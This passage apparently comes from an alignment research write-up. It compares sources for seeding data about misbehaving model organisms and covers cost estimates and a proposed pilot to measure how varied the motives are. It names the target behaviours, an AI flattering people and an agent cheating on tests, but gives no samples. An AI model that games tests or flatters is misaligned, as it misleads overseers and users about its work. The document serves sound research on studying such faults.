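| Human examples | Writing time, then ordinary generation | High, because people specify the act and motive | Limited by what the writers can imagine |
| Real incidents | Cheap to reuse, expensive to investigate | Low at first, higher once researchers adapt them | High for the events, lower for details the builder adds |
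| Base-model drafts | Two rounds of generation, plus checking | Low until researchers filter the drafts | Uncertain, because drafts can be varied without being plausible |

The work behind each source differs mainly in who has to do it. At 15 minutes each, 175 human outlines would take about 44 hours to write. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, plus three people's time. No organism project could pay that for each seed, but anyone can reuse the published findings. Base-model drafts need the least human writing, though somebody still has to check that a judge can recognise the behaviour in them.

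Human examples are probably the best starting point for a fault such as flattery, which people see often but incident reports rarely cover. Real incidents are more useful for an agent that cheats on tests, because the motives depend on details that writers may not think of. Base-model drafts suit the parts of the data where control matters least, such as the setting and the events leading up to the misbehaviour.

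Researchers could test these choices with a small pilot. One assistant model would write 300 conversations from each kind of starting material and 300 without any, all about the same fault. Judges from other companies would label the motives without knowing the source. The most useful measure would be the number of motives that appear with a given source but not in the set written without any, since a source could raise the overall diversity score just by varying the settings.
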